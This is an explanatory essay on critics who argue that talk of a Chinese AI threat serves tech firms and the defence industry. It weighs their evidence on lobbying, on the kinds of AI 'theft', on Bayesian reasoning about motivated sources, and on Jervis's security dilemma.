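# Restraint-oriented and anti-militarist critics of the Chinese AI threat

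## Who the critics are and what they object to

Since about 2017, many American politicians, military officials and technology executives have used the race framing, which describes artificial intelligence (AI) development as a contest that the United States must win against China. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum said, "The U.S. cannot lose to China in the AI arms race," in a clip replayed on the Brookings podcast *Are the US and China really in an AI race?* The related theft framing attributes Chinese AI progress mainly to theft, or treats theft by or for China as the main security risk to American AI firms.

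The most prominent critics work at the Quincy Institute for Responsible Statecraft, a foreign policy think tank in Washington, and at the AI Now Institute, a research group that studies the power of the companies building AI. They hold that talk of a Chinese AI threat benefits technology firms and the defence industry and builds political support for an arms race. Anti-war campaigners, environmental groups and some academics make similar arguments, though they often mean different things by them.

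### How the race framing arose

In 2017 China's State Council, the country's cabinet, published a plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030, and American technology and defence circles took notice immediately, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. That November Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, told a security conference that China would catch up by 2020 and dominate the AI industries by 2030. The AI Now Institute's *Tracking the US and China AI Arms Race*, a timeline of such statements, begins with his forecast. Schmidt went on to chair the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress set up in 2018. In their final report, in 2021, the commissioners warned that the country was unprepared and asked for a fivefold rise in the Pentagon's AI spending and for tighter export controls, meaning government limits on selling advanced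 chips, chipmaking tools or AI models abroad. The Biden administration introduced sweeping controls on chips in October 2022. In January 2025 the Chinese startup DeepSeek released R1, a model that rivalled American ones with a small fraction of the computing power that people assumed its competitors needed. Liu and Widder (2026), in *The ‘AI Arms Race’ is Unhinged*, recall that within days the Senate's Democratic leader, Chuck Schumer, was repeating the phrase "Sputnik moment", after the Soviet satellite that alarmed Americans in 1957. A writer for The Intercept had mocked the same comparison in July 2019, when Politico was already asking whether another Sputnik moment was around the corner.

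### Restraint think tanks

The Quincy Institute launched in autumn 2019 with early money from Charles Koch and George Soros, whom *The Quincy Institute vs. John Quincy Adams*, a critical essay from the rival Hudson Institute, calls an "unlikely duo". Its staff argue for restraint, the view that US foreign policy should rely far less on military dominance and more on diplomacy. At the launch, the founders complained in the institute's *Transpartisan Foreign Policy Think Tank and Action Tank Launches in DC* that military intervention had become the default and "armed dominance an end in itself". The institute also says that the military-industrial complex, the alliance of armed forces and arms makers that President Eisenhower warned about, has narrowed the debate in Washington. Quincy was therefore already suspicious of people who profit from a threat before its staff applied that suspicion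 to AI.

Much of the group's commentary appears in its online magazine, Responsible Statecraft, which also prints outside contributors and does not necessarily represent the institute's position. *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'*, a typical article from 2024, contrasts AI with the nuclear arms race. Governments built the nuclear technology, but most AI breakthroughs come from companies. This affects the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes for its own safety make another feel less safe and respond in kind. With AI, companies pursuing a market take many of those steps, and no government fully controls them. The same companies tell lawmakers that regulation would hand the lead to China. The writer objects that the industry uses the race as "a shield against regulation", and that people in a hurry to be first will give too little weight to warnings about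 any particular system. The writer also accepts that some executives want profit and sincerely want the American military to stay ahead.

### AI ethics and accountability groups

Meredith Whittaker, who had worked at Google, co-founded AI Now at New York University. She called the industry's warnings about China "a really convenient narrative", a remark the institute reposted under the title *The Phony Patriots of Silicon Valley*. In 2021 Whittaker, Ahmed and Kak opened an essay series on the subject by objecting that American accounts treat China as a monolith, often in Sinophobic terms, and that talk of an arms race helps large technology firms expand and deflects calls to regulate them.

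The fullest early statement of this criticism is the AI Now Institute's *US-China AI Race* (2023). It mainly objects that industry and national security figures invoke the race "to push back against regulatory intervention", especially on antitrust and data privacy, and to win state support for large-scale AI. It cites executives' statements and lobbying papers as evidence. Two years later, the institute's *AI Arms Race 2.0* argued that the framing had grown from a defence against regulation into a way to get subsidies, investment and favourable trade policy, and that it now made the leading firms look too strategically important to fail.

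Most of this is an interest argument: the argument that a claim deserves suspicion because those who make it gain from its being believed.

Shuxian Liu and David Gray Widder, academic allies of this group, object instead to a loop in which claims about a race justify spending and restrictions, these change the world, and people then cite the changes as proof of the race. They base this on a comparison of how US officials, Chinese state media, and users of Reddit and the Chinese site Zhihu talked about DeepSeek in the months after R1. Their best example is the chip behind R1. Because of export controls, Nvidia built a weakened processor, the H800, that it could legally sell in China. DeepSeek did well with it, and officials in Washington took that success as a reason for more controls, while Chinese state media took it as proof that controls do not work. The study is good evidence of how each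 side reads events, but it can't show how capable Chinese AI is because it analyzes only what people wrote.

### Anti-war campaigners and scholars

Megan Russell runs the "China is Not Our Enemy" campaign at CODEPINK, an American anti-war group. Russell (2026) objects in *Tech Race, Resource Wars, and the Cost of Militarization* that Washington is damaging the strengths it sets out to protect. Her examples are suspicion of scientific collaboration and restrictions on Chinese electric vehicles and solar panels.

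*How Big Tech and Silicon Valley are Transforming the Military-Industrial Complex* (2024), by the anthropologist Roberto González of San José State University, traces the spread of military contracting from the Washington area to Silicon Valley. González wrote the paper for Brown University's Costs of War project.

Two opinion pieces from 2026 tie the subject to data centres, which had become a local political issue across the country. *The 'AI Race' Against China Is a Dangerous, Dishonest Narrative*, published in October on the progressive news site Common Dreams, argues that AI hype has merged with "China threat" hysteria to drive an unregulated building boom. The other, *The Real “AI Race” Isn’t With China*, is a July piece by Food & Water Watch, an environmental group that campaigns against large data centres. Common Dreams also ran that piece.

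These critics disagree about AI itself. The Responsible Statecraft contributor urges readers to heed experts who say the risks of AI are real, and fears a race because the technology may turn out to be powerful. Heidy Khlaaf, the AI Now Institute's chief AI scientist, fears a race because the armed forces may buy AI even if it doesn't work. In the institute's *The A.I. Cold War*, she complains of firms "promising unsubstantiated technologies" to the military while escaping safety scrutiny.

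### Four claims that critics run together

The claim that "the China threat is a story told by Big Tech" can mean that the threat is false, that it is exaggerated, that people use it for gain, or that the response to it does harm. Each could be true even if some of the others are not, and each needs its own evidence.

Food & Water Watch comes closest to calling the threat false. It says the race "isn't grounded in reality" because American firms are pursuing artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that can match people at most mental work, while Chinese developers concentrate on robots and products with built-in AI. It reasons that competitors with different goals are not in a race. But in the Common Dreams version of the text, it also concedes that China builds language models almost as quickly as American companies do, and even that the latest Chinese model outperforms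 the leading American ones. Countries with different aims can still compete for the same customers and military advantages, so a difference in aims is weak evidence that there is no threat.

The charge of exaggeration, or threat inflation, is more modest. It holds that a danger has been presented as greater, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports. The writer in Transformer, a publication whose main funder is a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, calls the race story "overstated" and points out that China's AI+ Initiative, its most comprehensive AI strategy, never mentions AGI. To support such a charge, a critic has to compare a particular warning with what was known at the time. The two camps do not divide neatly by how advanced they think Chinese AI is. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wants the United States to keep its lead, said in another clip on the Brookings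 podcast that China was "trailing substantially", which is a lower estimate of Chinese AI than Food & Water Watch gives.

AI Now's main claim is that people use the threat for gain. Lobbying records, contracts and job histories can support that claim, but they don't show whether the threat is real, since people can profit from a real threat too. The institute's own writers mostly keep these questions separate. They call the Chinese government's record of surveillance well documented, and Whittaker and colleagues set out to separate "legitimate concerns from ungrounded bluster". Food & Water Watch is less careful when it calls the race "a convenient lie". Evidence that a claim is convenient is a reason to check it, but showing that it is a lie also requires evidence that it is untrue and that the people repeating it know so.

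Finally, a critic can believe the danger is real and still object to Washington's response. Graylin, an honorary fellow at the Asia Society's Center for China Analysis who belongs to none of the three groups, does so in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race*. He accepts that the competition and its risks are real, but argues that building as fast as possible while denying China chips could leave the United States worse off than the threat itself would. Because this claim is about the effects of policy, evidence of lobbying does little to prove it. It is also the claim that would still stand if the warnings about China proved accurate.

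### Four things that "stealing our AI" can mean

In April 2026 the House of Representatives' select committee on China held a hearing called "China's Campaign to Steal America's AI Edge". One witness, Kyle Chan, described something that is not theft at all: Chan (2026), in *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, opens with China's own effort to develop AI at every level, starting with chips and computing infrastructure. The committee's chairman, John Moolenaar, spoke about smuggled chips and singled out a $2.5 billion case, according to AEI's *How China Is Meddling in America's AI Debate*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank. Smuggling is a crime, but a smuggler has normally paid for the goods. The word "steal" covers at least four different acts:

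| Act | How it works | What the taker gets |
|---|---|---|
| Insiders take trade secrets | An employee copies designs, code or training methods and carries them to a rival | Know-how, which still takes chips and engineers to use |
| Intruders copy model weights | Hackers break into a developer's systems and copy the learned numbers that make up a trained model | The model itself |
| Distillation | A developer puts many questions to someone else's model and trains its own model on the answers | A new model with some of the abilities of the old one |
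| Chip smuggling | Traders send controlled chips to China through front companies or third countries | Hardware for training and running models |

Distillation is the hardest of these to classify. Companies routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. It becomes adversarial distillation when a developer covertly distils another company's model against that company's terms. Even then, the original weights never leave the provider's computers, and part of the dispute is whether this is theft or a breach of contract. Anyone may download the weights of an open-weight model, so a Chinese firm that builds on an American one within its licence has not stolen anything.

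Evidence for one of these acts is not evidence for another. For example, a smuggling conviction is not evidence that hackers have copied any weights. The acts also have different remedies: customs enforcement for smuggling, computer security for weight theft, and checks on customer accounts for distillation.

These groups write mostly against the race framing and much less about theft, partly because AI Now's main texts on the race, from 2021, 2023 and 2025, came before the theft disclosures of 2026. When theft did come up earlier, the critics tended to treat it as another example of rhetoric. In 2019 the Intercept writer used the investor Peter Thiel's claim that Chinese spies had compromised Google's AI work to illustrate militarism, without asking whether it was true. The AI Now Institute timeline includes a 2023 warning from the FBI director about the volume of data stolen by China, again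 without comment on whether the thefts had happened. The Food & Water Watch piece instead accuses American technology companies of stealing "the wealth of human knowledge".

When copying does come up in the case against the race, it can support the critics' argument. In Lawfare in May 2026, the legal scholars Arbel and Tokson call AI knowledge "leaky" and say that rivals rapidly copy and distil it. They give this as a reason to doubt that AI competition works like a race at all. Officials who describe this copying as theft conclude from the same leakiness that the United States must lock its technology down.

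## The claim that the China threat serves industry and the Pentagon

In the critics' account, a company or an official first describes China as a rival that is catching up or already ahead. Delay then looks dangerous, and a privacy bill or a safety test starts to look like help for Beijing. Companies use that urgency to ask for public money, military contracts and relief from regulation. Once the government depends on them enough, it can't let them fail.

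The AI Now Institute's 2023 text on the race documents the early part of this sequence, mostly from fights over antitrust and privacy. Its 2025 chapter, *AI Arms Race 2.0*, covers the later steps. It adds that the race may bring American firms "patronage" from foreign governments as well as their own, because many countries want a place in the market. It also reports that OpenAI threatened to move its business elsewhere if Washington did not support it enough. In 2024, while Donald Trump was promising to repeal President Biden's executive order on AI, a Responsible Statecraft contributor put more weight on speed and objected that Eric Schmidt's commission treated coming second as the main risk of AI.

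The critics disagree about how cynical the companies are. Heidy Khlaaf of the AI Now Institute calls the framing "simply a cover" for concentrating power and funding, while the Transformer writer accepts that some advocates are true believers with legitimate concerns. Khlaaf's claim is harder to prove because it requires evidence of what executives privately think. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) compares the technology lobby to earlier groups that had privileged information and a narrow interest in competitive policies, and that exaggerated foreign threats. This comparison doesn't depend on bad faith. AI companies know far more than outsiders about their own models and about attempts to copy them, so the public often has to take their word.

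### Antitrust and privacy bills

When Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Facebook, testified to the Senate in April 2018, an Associated Press photographer captured his notes. They included a prepared answer to the idea of splitting up the company: "break up strengthens Chinese companies." Zuckerberg also told senators that restrictions on facial recognition could leave Americans behind Chinese competitors. In 2019 Sheryl Sandberg, then Facebook's chief operating officer, warned that nobody was going to break up the Chinese companies. The AI Now Institute collected these statements. The notes are the most telling, since outsiders rarely see the arguments a company prepares.

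Trade groups then took the argument further. In September 2021 the Computer & Communications Industry Association, whose members include Amazon, Apple, Google and Facebook, published a paper arguing that antitrust bills before the House endangered national security. The association objected that one bill would make American companies share data with outside organisations, including foreign ones, and that another would restrict mergers by American companies but not by their foreign rivals. Twelve former senior defence officials followed with a similarly worded letter. Politico found that all of them had ties to organisations that Big Tech funded or had links with. A year later a vice president of the US Chamber of Commerce said that a federal privacy bill could make American companies less competitive during a "global race with China".

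These cases establish that companies and their lobbyists invoked China to oppose particular bills, but not that their objections were wrong. The institute lists the trade group's objections without answering them one by one. It responds better to the broader claim that Chinese companies operate without rules. Chinese regulators had by then moved against Alibaba and Tencent on antitrust grounds, and China had a growing body of data protection law, though the institute cautions that such laws don't guarantee enforcement. Eco-Business' *US tech leaders are urgently calling for rules on AI* also describes an extensive Chinese framework for AI risks. These rules weaken the argument that regulation would handicap Americans against unregulated rivals, whatever the motives of the lobbyists who make it.

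The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank with little sympathy for the restraint camp, made the same accusation. Its *Big Tech Promotes a Big Lie* called the companies' national security defence "bogus fearmongering" and pointed out that the companies relied heavily on cheap Chinese labour. Critics can therefore be suspicious of this lobbying without wanting a smaller military.

When the Senate held hearings on AI in 2023 and 2024, industry witnesses often invoked rivalry between countries. *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI* (2026), a thematic analysis of those hearings, found that several senators then took up the link between unrestricted AI development and American values. One speaker cautioned against adopting China's regulations. Speakers have therefore used China to argue against American rules in two inconsistent ways. Some have warned that Chinese companies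 face too few rules for Americans to compete with them, and others that China has the kind of rules Americans should avoid. The order of speakers doesn't show that the witnesses persuaded the senators, though, since some senators may have held these views for years.

### American Edge and California's safety bill

Facebook, which became Meta in October 2021, also funded the American Edge Project, an advocacy group incorporated in late 2019 that presents itself as a coalition for American innovation. The Tech Transparency Project's *Working the Refs* describes the group's first advertisement, in August 2020, as an uplifting spot about technology keeping people connected during the pandemic, with no discussion of policy. Campaign for Accountability's *TTP Investigation*, which summarises the Tech Transparency Project's research on the group's 2020 tax filing and ad purchases, says the wider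 campaign appealed to small business and to fear of China to turn lawmakers against antitrust enforcement. The group also gave grants to coalition members who promoted its message and commissioned opinion polls that, in the investigators' view, it had designed to scare legislators. Eli Clifton reported in Responsible Statecraft that the group had joined the weapons industry in playing up the threat from China and Russia.

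Published figures for Meta's contribution differ. Transformer's *Meta-funded group floods Facebook with anti-AI regulation ads* gives $38 million over the 2019 and 2020 fiscal years, citing tax records. The Daily Upside's *Meta Bankrolled Influential Anti-Antitrust Lobbying Group* cites a CNBC report of a single $34 million gift from an anonymous donor, whom a source identified to CNBC as Facebook. The filing behind that report mostly covers 2021, but an organisation's 2020 fiscal year can run well into 2021, so the $34 million is probably already included in the $38 million. The Responsible Statecraft contributor puts the total at more than $85 million. Later gifts could explain the difference, but the $38 million figure is better documented.

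Between 6 and 7.5 million people saw the group's Facebook ads against AI regulation, according to Transformer. Many of the ads urged people to write to their representatives, and a template letter warned that China was extending its lead in AI patent filings. The ads did not name the legislation they opposed. A poll at the time found that both Republican and Democratic voters cared more about a careful approach than about being first, so the letters would have misled lawmakers about public opinion.

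The China argument also featured in the 2024 fight over California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have required companies to test their most powerful models for safety before release. Transformer reports that Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm, paid for a website warning that the bill would "let China take the lead on AI". But the Responsible Statecraft contributor, who is hostile to the industry, acknowledges that the industry's advocates also relied widely on economic arguments about innovation, and thinks the security argument is more effective in Washington than in California. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September, objecting that it covered only the largest and most expensive models. Although companies used the China argument against SB 1047, the bill's defeat is therefore a poor example of that argument deciding an outcome.

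The companies' inconsistency on regulation gives critics another reason for suspicion. In 2023 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told a Senate hearing that regulation was "essential". Fifteen months later he was lobbying against what AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* calls a minor safety provision. This is a reason to discount what Altman says about regulation, but it is not evidence about how good Chinese models are.

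Whether a safety law would hand China the lead depends on the law and the technology. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that the quality of a large general-purpose model depends mainly on the computing power used to train it, and that the United States' advantage in computing power carries over to its models. This argument could be wrong, for example if Chinese developers learned to do much more with fewer chips. But unlike an accusation about motives, it also answers executives who sincerely believe that a safety law would hand China the lead.

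### Public money and military contracts

The day after Trump's inauguration in January 2025, Alexandr Wang, then chief executive of the AI company Scale AI, took out a full-page advertisement in The Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". Wang had also told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much on AI as the United States. Scale AI received a $249 million deal from the Defense Department in 2022. Palantir, a data analysis company whose chief executive, Alex Karp, says that either America or its adversaries will own AI, won contracts worth up to $10 billion, a ceiling that can be well above what the government spends. Transformer presents these statements and contracts together, and they show a plain conflict of interest, since both men urged Congress to buy what their companies sell. But the article dates Scale's deal and not Wang's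 testimony, so it doesn't show that the warning came before the deal.

The Pentagon's requests for AI money more than doubled, from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, according to the same article. This was still far short of the fivefold rise that Schmidt's commission wanted, and Congress decides how much to grant. Microsoft alone has invested $13 billion in OpenAI. If direct military spending on AI is this small beside private investment, the largest developers probably have more to gain from light regulation, cheap power and favourable copyright law than from the Pentagon's AI budget. This reasoning doesn't apply to specialist defence contractors such as Palantir.

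OpenAI asked for help of the first kind in 2025, when the White House invited comments on its AI Action Plan. According to Transformer, the company's submission mentioned China more than 30 times and in every policy proposal. OpenAI gave beating China as the reason to build data centres faster, have the government adopt more AI, and let developers train models on copyrighted work. The AI Now Institute singles out the copyright request, which OpenAI presented as a matter of national security. The security reasoning has some basis, because a Chinese developer that ignores copyright may have more training data than an American one that obeys it. But the same reasoning would excuse American companies from any law that burdens them and that a Chinese competitor might disregard.

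An older episode is more damaging to OpenAI. According to a New Yorker report that the Transformer writer cites, Altman warned American intelligence officials in 2017 of a Chinese "AGI Manhattan Project" and said that OpenAI would need billions of dollars of public money to match it. One official who heard the claim later concluded that it "was just being used as a sales pitch". Most of the other evidence shows companies drawing convenient conclusions from real Chinese competition, whereas here Altman made a specific factual claim to support a request for money.

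Public money can reach large companies even when the government means to help their smaller rivals. The National AI Research Resource was a plan to give researchers across the country computing power and data, partly because of worries that a few companies dominated the field. The AI Now Institute's writers objected that the government would have to license the infrastructure from those same companies. The director of the Stanford institute that takes credit for the idea said the government did not need to build its own because commercial cloud providers were already investing heavily. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) reports that the push for supremacy over China had also given smaller companies grounds to lobby for government favours.

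Some companies have also changed their rules on military work. In January 2024 OpenAI dropped its ban on military uses, and that November Meta offered its Llama models to the government for national security purposes. Google ended its long-standing ban on AI for weapons in February 2025. Writers at the AI Now Institute connect these changes to the Biden administration's decision to treat AI as a security matter. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner 2024) describes a parallel change in what the leading AI labs and their investors published. Over about two years they moved from promising benefits for all humanity to describing a contest with a winner and a loser, in which they needed support from the national security apparatus. This pattern is consistent with a search for contracts, but also with a sincere change of mind as the models became more capable.

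Much of this evidence comes from a May 2026 article in Transformer by a resident journalist at the Tarbell Center. It is based on the journalist's forthcoming paper with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Coleman Snell and Transformer's editor, Shakeel Hashim. The four trace how technology companies have used the argument about a Chinese threat to seek export controls, military partnerships and lighter regulation. The article gives no rule for choosing its examples and no count of lobbying that left China out. The examples can show that the argument was common and that powerful people used it, but showing how heavily companies relied on it would require something like a random sample of lobbying documents.

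### Why a motive does not make a claim false

Companies gain from saying that China is a threat and would say so whether or not it was true, so their statements are weak evidence that it is one. Their motives also don't show that the threat isn't real.

An invented example shows how weak. Suppose a reader starts with a probability of 0.5 that Chinese theft from American AI firms is serious. An AI firm then announces that it is. Knowing that the firm has something to gain, the reader assumes that it would make this announcement with probability 0.9 if theft were serious, and with probability 0.6 even if theft were not. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, gives

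(0.5 × 0.9) ÷ (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.6) = 0.45 ÷ 0.75 = 0.6

The announcement raises the reader's belief only from 0.5 to 0.6 because its probability is 0.9 if the claim is true and 0.6 if it is false, a likelihood ratio of 1.5. If an independent source also reports that theft is serious, and that report is four times as likely if this is true as if it is false, the reader's belief rises further. Multiplying the earlier odds of 1.5 to 1 by 4 gives 6 to 1, a probability of about 0.86.

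| What the reader has heard (invented figures) | Combined likelihood ratio | Probability that theft is serious |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | none | 0.50 |
| A firm that would announce theft just as readily if it were minor | 1 | 0.50 |
| The firm in the example | 1.5 | 0.60 |
| That firm, and an agency that only repeats its report | 1.5 × 1 | 0.60 |
| That firm, and an agency with some evidence of its own | 1.5 × 2 | 0.75 |
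| That firm, and a fully independent source | 1.5 × 4 | 0.86 |

Even if a firm would make the announcement regardless of the facts, the reader's belief that theft is serious stays at 0.5, where it began. The announcement would lower that belief only if the firm were more likely to complain of theft when it was minor than when it was serious, and a profit motive alone gives no reason to expect that. In the example, the firm stays quiet with probability 0.1 if theft is serious and 0.4 if it isn't, so its silence would lower the reader's belief to 0.2, a larger change than its announcement would cause.

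The 0.6 figure for a false alarm may also be too high. A firm that reports a theft admits that its security failed, which can worry customers and investors. An executive who warns in general terms that China is catching up takes no such risk, so a specific report of a breach usually deserves more weight than a general warning from the same company.

### Companies that want opposite things

The AI Now Institute concedes that the industry does not have a single interest in the China threat. It calls the newer race framing a "double-edged sword" for some companies, because restrictions on chip exports close off a huge market, and describes Nvidia and Oracle as deeply unhappy about this. Nvidia has responded by promoting "sovereign AI", its term for countries building AI with their own infrastructure and workforce, which would give Nvidia new customers for its chips.

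Executives have disagreed in public about selling advanced chips to China. At an Axios event in September 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, said that doing so "is mortgaging our future as a country". Lisa Su, who runs the chipmaker AMD, disagreed and wanted to spread American technology around the world, as Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reports. The Trump administration was then planning to let Nvidia and AMD sell chips to China and to take 15 percent of the revenue. Both executives' positions suit their companies, since Anthropic competes with Chinese developers who need chips and AMD sells chips. Yet Su also said that the government should control exports of AMD's most advanced chips. A statement that costs the speaker money is stronger evidence than one that earns it, so Su's concession supports some controls better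 than anything Amodei said.

The interest argument predicts these positions on trade fairly well. Phenomenal World (2025) uses it to explain why Washington's earlier agreement on restricting technology was breaking down, arguing that American technology executives had earned as much as they could under hardware controls and were looking abroad. But the interest argument can't settle which policy is right, because Nvidia and Anthropic both profit from the policies they favor. Nvidia says that America wins by sharing its technology with the world, and Anthropic says that it wins by keeping advanced chips from China, so at least one of them is mistaken.

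The argument may also fit any position a company takes. When AI companies asked for regulation in 2023, *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* warned that limits on computing power or new safety standards could keep smaller competitors out of the market. When the same companies later opposed regulation, critics said that they wanted to escape accountability. Each explanation is plausible, but if the argument fits both positions, neither is evidence for it. Critics can test the argument by stating in advance which company gains from which policy, and then looking for companies that act against that interest.

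### Whether lobbying changed policy

Several people in a position to know say the China argument works. Marc Andreessen, a co-founder of Andreessen Horowitz, has said that policymakers who favour regulating AI change their tone when he brings up China. In 2024 the Responsible Statecraft contributor also cited Steve Scalise, the Republican leader in the House, who had said his party would not support meaningful AI regulation because it wanted to preserve American technological dominance. A year later, at the event where Amodei and Su disagreed, Senator Ted Cruz put beating China ahead of regulating AI. Samm Sacks, a China specialist at the think tank New America, told Transformer it was an "open secret" that saying "China" could get anything done in Washington. Scalise's statement is the strongest of these because he had power over the outcome and gave the reason himself. Andreessen's is weaker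 because an investor who lobbies has an interest in seeming persuasive.

None of this shows that lobbyists gave politicians the idea. In *Analysing the US-China “AI Cold War” Narrative*, He and Heeks (2025) reviewed the academic and policy literature and concluded that state actors and policy commentators largely drive the framing, because they see AI's military uses as vital to national security. If so, the companies may be exploiting a belief that officials already hold.

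The chip controls of October 2022 support He and Heeks's argument. They were the most consequential American policy on Chinese AI, and they hurt Nvidia, one of the most powerful companies in the industry. WIRED's reporting, which Transformer summarises, traces them to a small group of officials who had spent time at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, and the White House science office. Critics can point out that companies such as Anthropic benefited, and that the foundation behind much of this research had earlier given $30 million to OpenAI, but the grant is weak evidence that OpenAI or Anthropic wrote the policy.

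Private conversations are useful evidence because people who use a story as cover have less reason to keep it up in private. Axios reporters recalled that "every background conversation" they had with Biden's senior officials came back to China, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes them as saying the officials were "unusually blunt in private". The officials seem to have believed what they said, though the interviews don't show who had convinced them.

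Political donations are also poor evidence of cause. Nvidia, Microsoft, Qualcomm, Alphabet, Amazon and Meta each gave $1 million to Trump's inauguration fund, but together they gave only $6 million of a record $239 million. Leading the Future, a political fund that Andreessen Horowitz launched with OpenAI's Greg Brockman, is a more serious effort. It raised over $100 million to support candidates who favour AI and to oppose policies that would help China gain "global AI superiority". A researcher would need to compare similar legislators who did and did not receive such money, or find a draft that lobbyists wrote, to show that it changed a law.

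The lobbying also failed in July 2021, when President Biden signed an executive order on competition that rejected the industry's reasoning. The order stated that the answer to powerful foreign monopolies was more competition at home, not tolerance of domestic monopolies. To its credit, the AI Now Institute reports this failure alongside its evidence of lobbying.

### Government agencies as a second source

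Officials who warn about China, like those in the invented example, are often only partly independent sources. An agency investigating the theft of an AI model depends on the developer for logs and for an account of what the intruders took. If the agency repeats what the company told it, its statement adds no new evidence. Agencies also have their own budgets and missions, and the Pentagon can more easily defend its requests for AI money when China looks strong.

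People also move between the two sides. Schmidt's commission closed in October 2021, and that month its leaders started a private group with the same goals, the Special Competitive Studies Project. Michael Kratsios went from Scale AI to run the White House science office. Mike Gallagher, who chaired the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, left Congress for Palantir. In *The NYT Op-Ed Page Just Published an AI Weapons Infomercial*, William Hartung of the Quincy Institute gives Gallagher's move as an example of the company's growing influence. A job history shows shared contacts and assumptions, and it may show a hope of future employment.

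Agencies also have sources that companies lack, such as intercepted communications and informants, and they sometimes contradict the industry, as when a government official dismissed Altman's Manhattan Project story as a sales pitch. Prosecutors in a theft case must produce evidence that a defence lawyer can challenge, so a conviction is far stronger evidence than a speech. A sensible reader would ask what the agency behind each official warning knows from sources other than the company.

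The same question applies to the critics, because their sources also overlap. The Responsible Statecraft contributor interviewed Hashim as an expert on whether the China argument works, but Hashim is also the editor of Transformer and a co-author of the paper behind its article. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* quotes Ó hÉigeartaigh, another co-author of that paper, for the view that American actors constructed the race almost entirely. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* relies on the AI Now Institute's timeline for its claim that Big Tech influenced the race. These publications therefore offer fewer independent investigations of the interest argument than their number suggests.

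## The claim that exaggerating the threat makes an arms race more likely

Critics of the race framing also argue that if Americans wrongly believe China is racing for dominance in AI, they will race too, and this will give China a reason to race. The argument does not depend on anyone's motives, because an honest mistake would do as much damage as a lie. It rests on the security dilemma, which the political scientist Robert Jervis analysed in the 1970s.

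### Jervis's security dilemma

*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) starts with Rousseau's story of a stag hunt. If all the hunters cooperate, they trap the stag and eat well, but if one of them leaves to chase a rabbit, the others get nothing. Every hunter prefers the stag, but he will still leave if he expects someone else to leave first. If he voices his suspicions, the others start to fear that he will leave, which makes them more likely to leave too. In the critics' view, American politicians are now voicing such suspicions about China.

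States also face the security dilemma, in which many of the things a state does to protect itself make other states less secure. A householder can put bars on the windows without threatening law-abiding neighbors. Britain needed a navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy strong enough to do that could also raid other countries' coasts and cut off their trade.

Jervis thinks that fear of being exploited drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A country that can survive being cheated can wait and see what others do. He adds that the dilemma is milder when defence has the advantage over attack and when defensive preparations look different from offensive ones. Offensive and defensive uses of AI are hard to tell apart, because the same model can help a programmer fix a security flaw or help a hacker exploit it.

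One of Jervis's examples closely matches the framing of AI as a race. In 1903 the writer of a British army memo considered whether to build a railway towards Seistan, near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The writer compared what would happen if Britain built a railway, if Russia built one and if both did, and recommended building. The writer never mentioned that neither country might build, which Jervis says strongly biased the analysis. People who say only that the United States "cannot lose" the AI race also leave out the possibility that neither country races.

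### The spiral model and the deterrence model

Jervis also described two opposite ways that misjudging an adversary can lead to war. In the spiral model, two states could settle their differences but exaggerate each other's hostility. Each makes threats to protect itself, which the other takes as proof of bad intentions. In the deterrence model, an aggressive state underestimates how willing others are to fight, and their concessions encourage it to demand more. Writers usually illustrate the spiral with the First World War and failed deterrence with the Second, although Jervis cautions in *War and Misperception* (1988) that neither war fits its model exactly.

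Conciliation is safer than threats if the spiral model applies, but more dangerous if the deterrence model does. Jervis concludes that people who argue over the models are mostly arguing about what the other state wants. The critics therefore need more than the theory to support their conclusion. They also need to be right about China's aims, or at least about how China would respond to American restraint.

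MIT OpenCourseWare's *The "Spiral Model" vs. the "Deterrence Model"*, a set of course notes based on Jervis's work, says concessions are riskier when the other state is an aggressor and knows it, when its claims are illegitimate, when it is strong, and when the thing it wants would help it take more later. China is strong, and advanced chips would increase its power, so there is reason for caution about selling it chips even if its aims are modest. The notes also warn that firmness can backfire against a state that sincerely believes its claims are legitimate.

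Jervis's reading of history gives the critics some support. He judges that states overestimate hostility more often than they underestimate it, partly because leaders assume that others understand their peaceful motives. He quotes Richard Perle, a former Pentagon official, who said that the United States should build up its arms when in doubt about Soviet intentions. Perle argued that if the Soviets turned out to be peaceful, the United States would only have wasted money. His argument leaves out the possibility that the build-up itself frightens the other side.

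But Jervis also warns that growing hostility is not proof of a spiral. Tension between the United States and Japan rose throughout the 1930s because their aims in China were incompatible, and clearer communication would not have removed the conflict. Britain underestimated the threat from Hitler by treating him as an insecure leader with limited grievances. If relations between the United States and China worsen as both spend more on AI, this will be consistent with both the critics' account and the view that the two countries want incompatible things.

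### How restraint writers apply the argument

Jake Werner, director of the Quincy Institute's East Asia program, applies similar reasoning to the economy. He argues in *An Opening for a New US–China Economic Relationship*, a May 2026 policy note, that Americans often cast China "in a sinister light" to justify excluding it from their economy. Once the two countries stop competing in business, he says, their rivalry shifts towards military competition, where Washington thinks it has the advantage. People who favour conflict can then use economic resentment to win support for aggressive military moves. Werner proposes to reverse this by inviting Chinese companies to invest in advanced American industries, on conditions such as sharing technology and creating good jobs.

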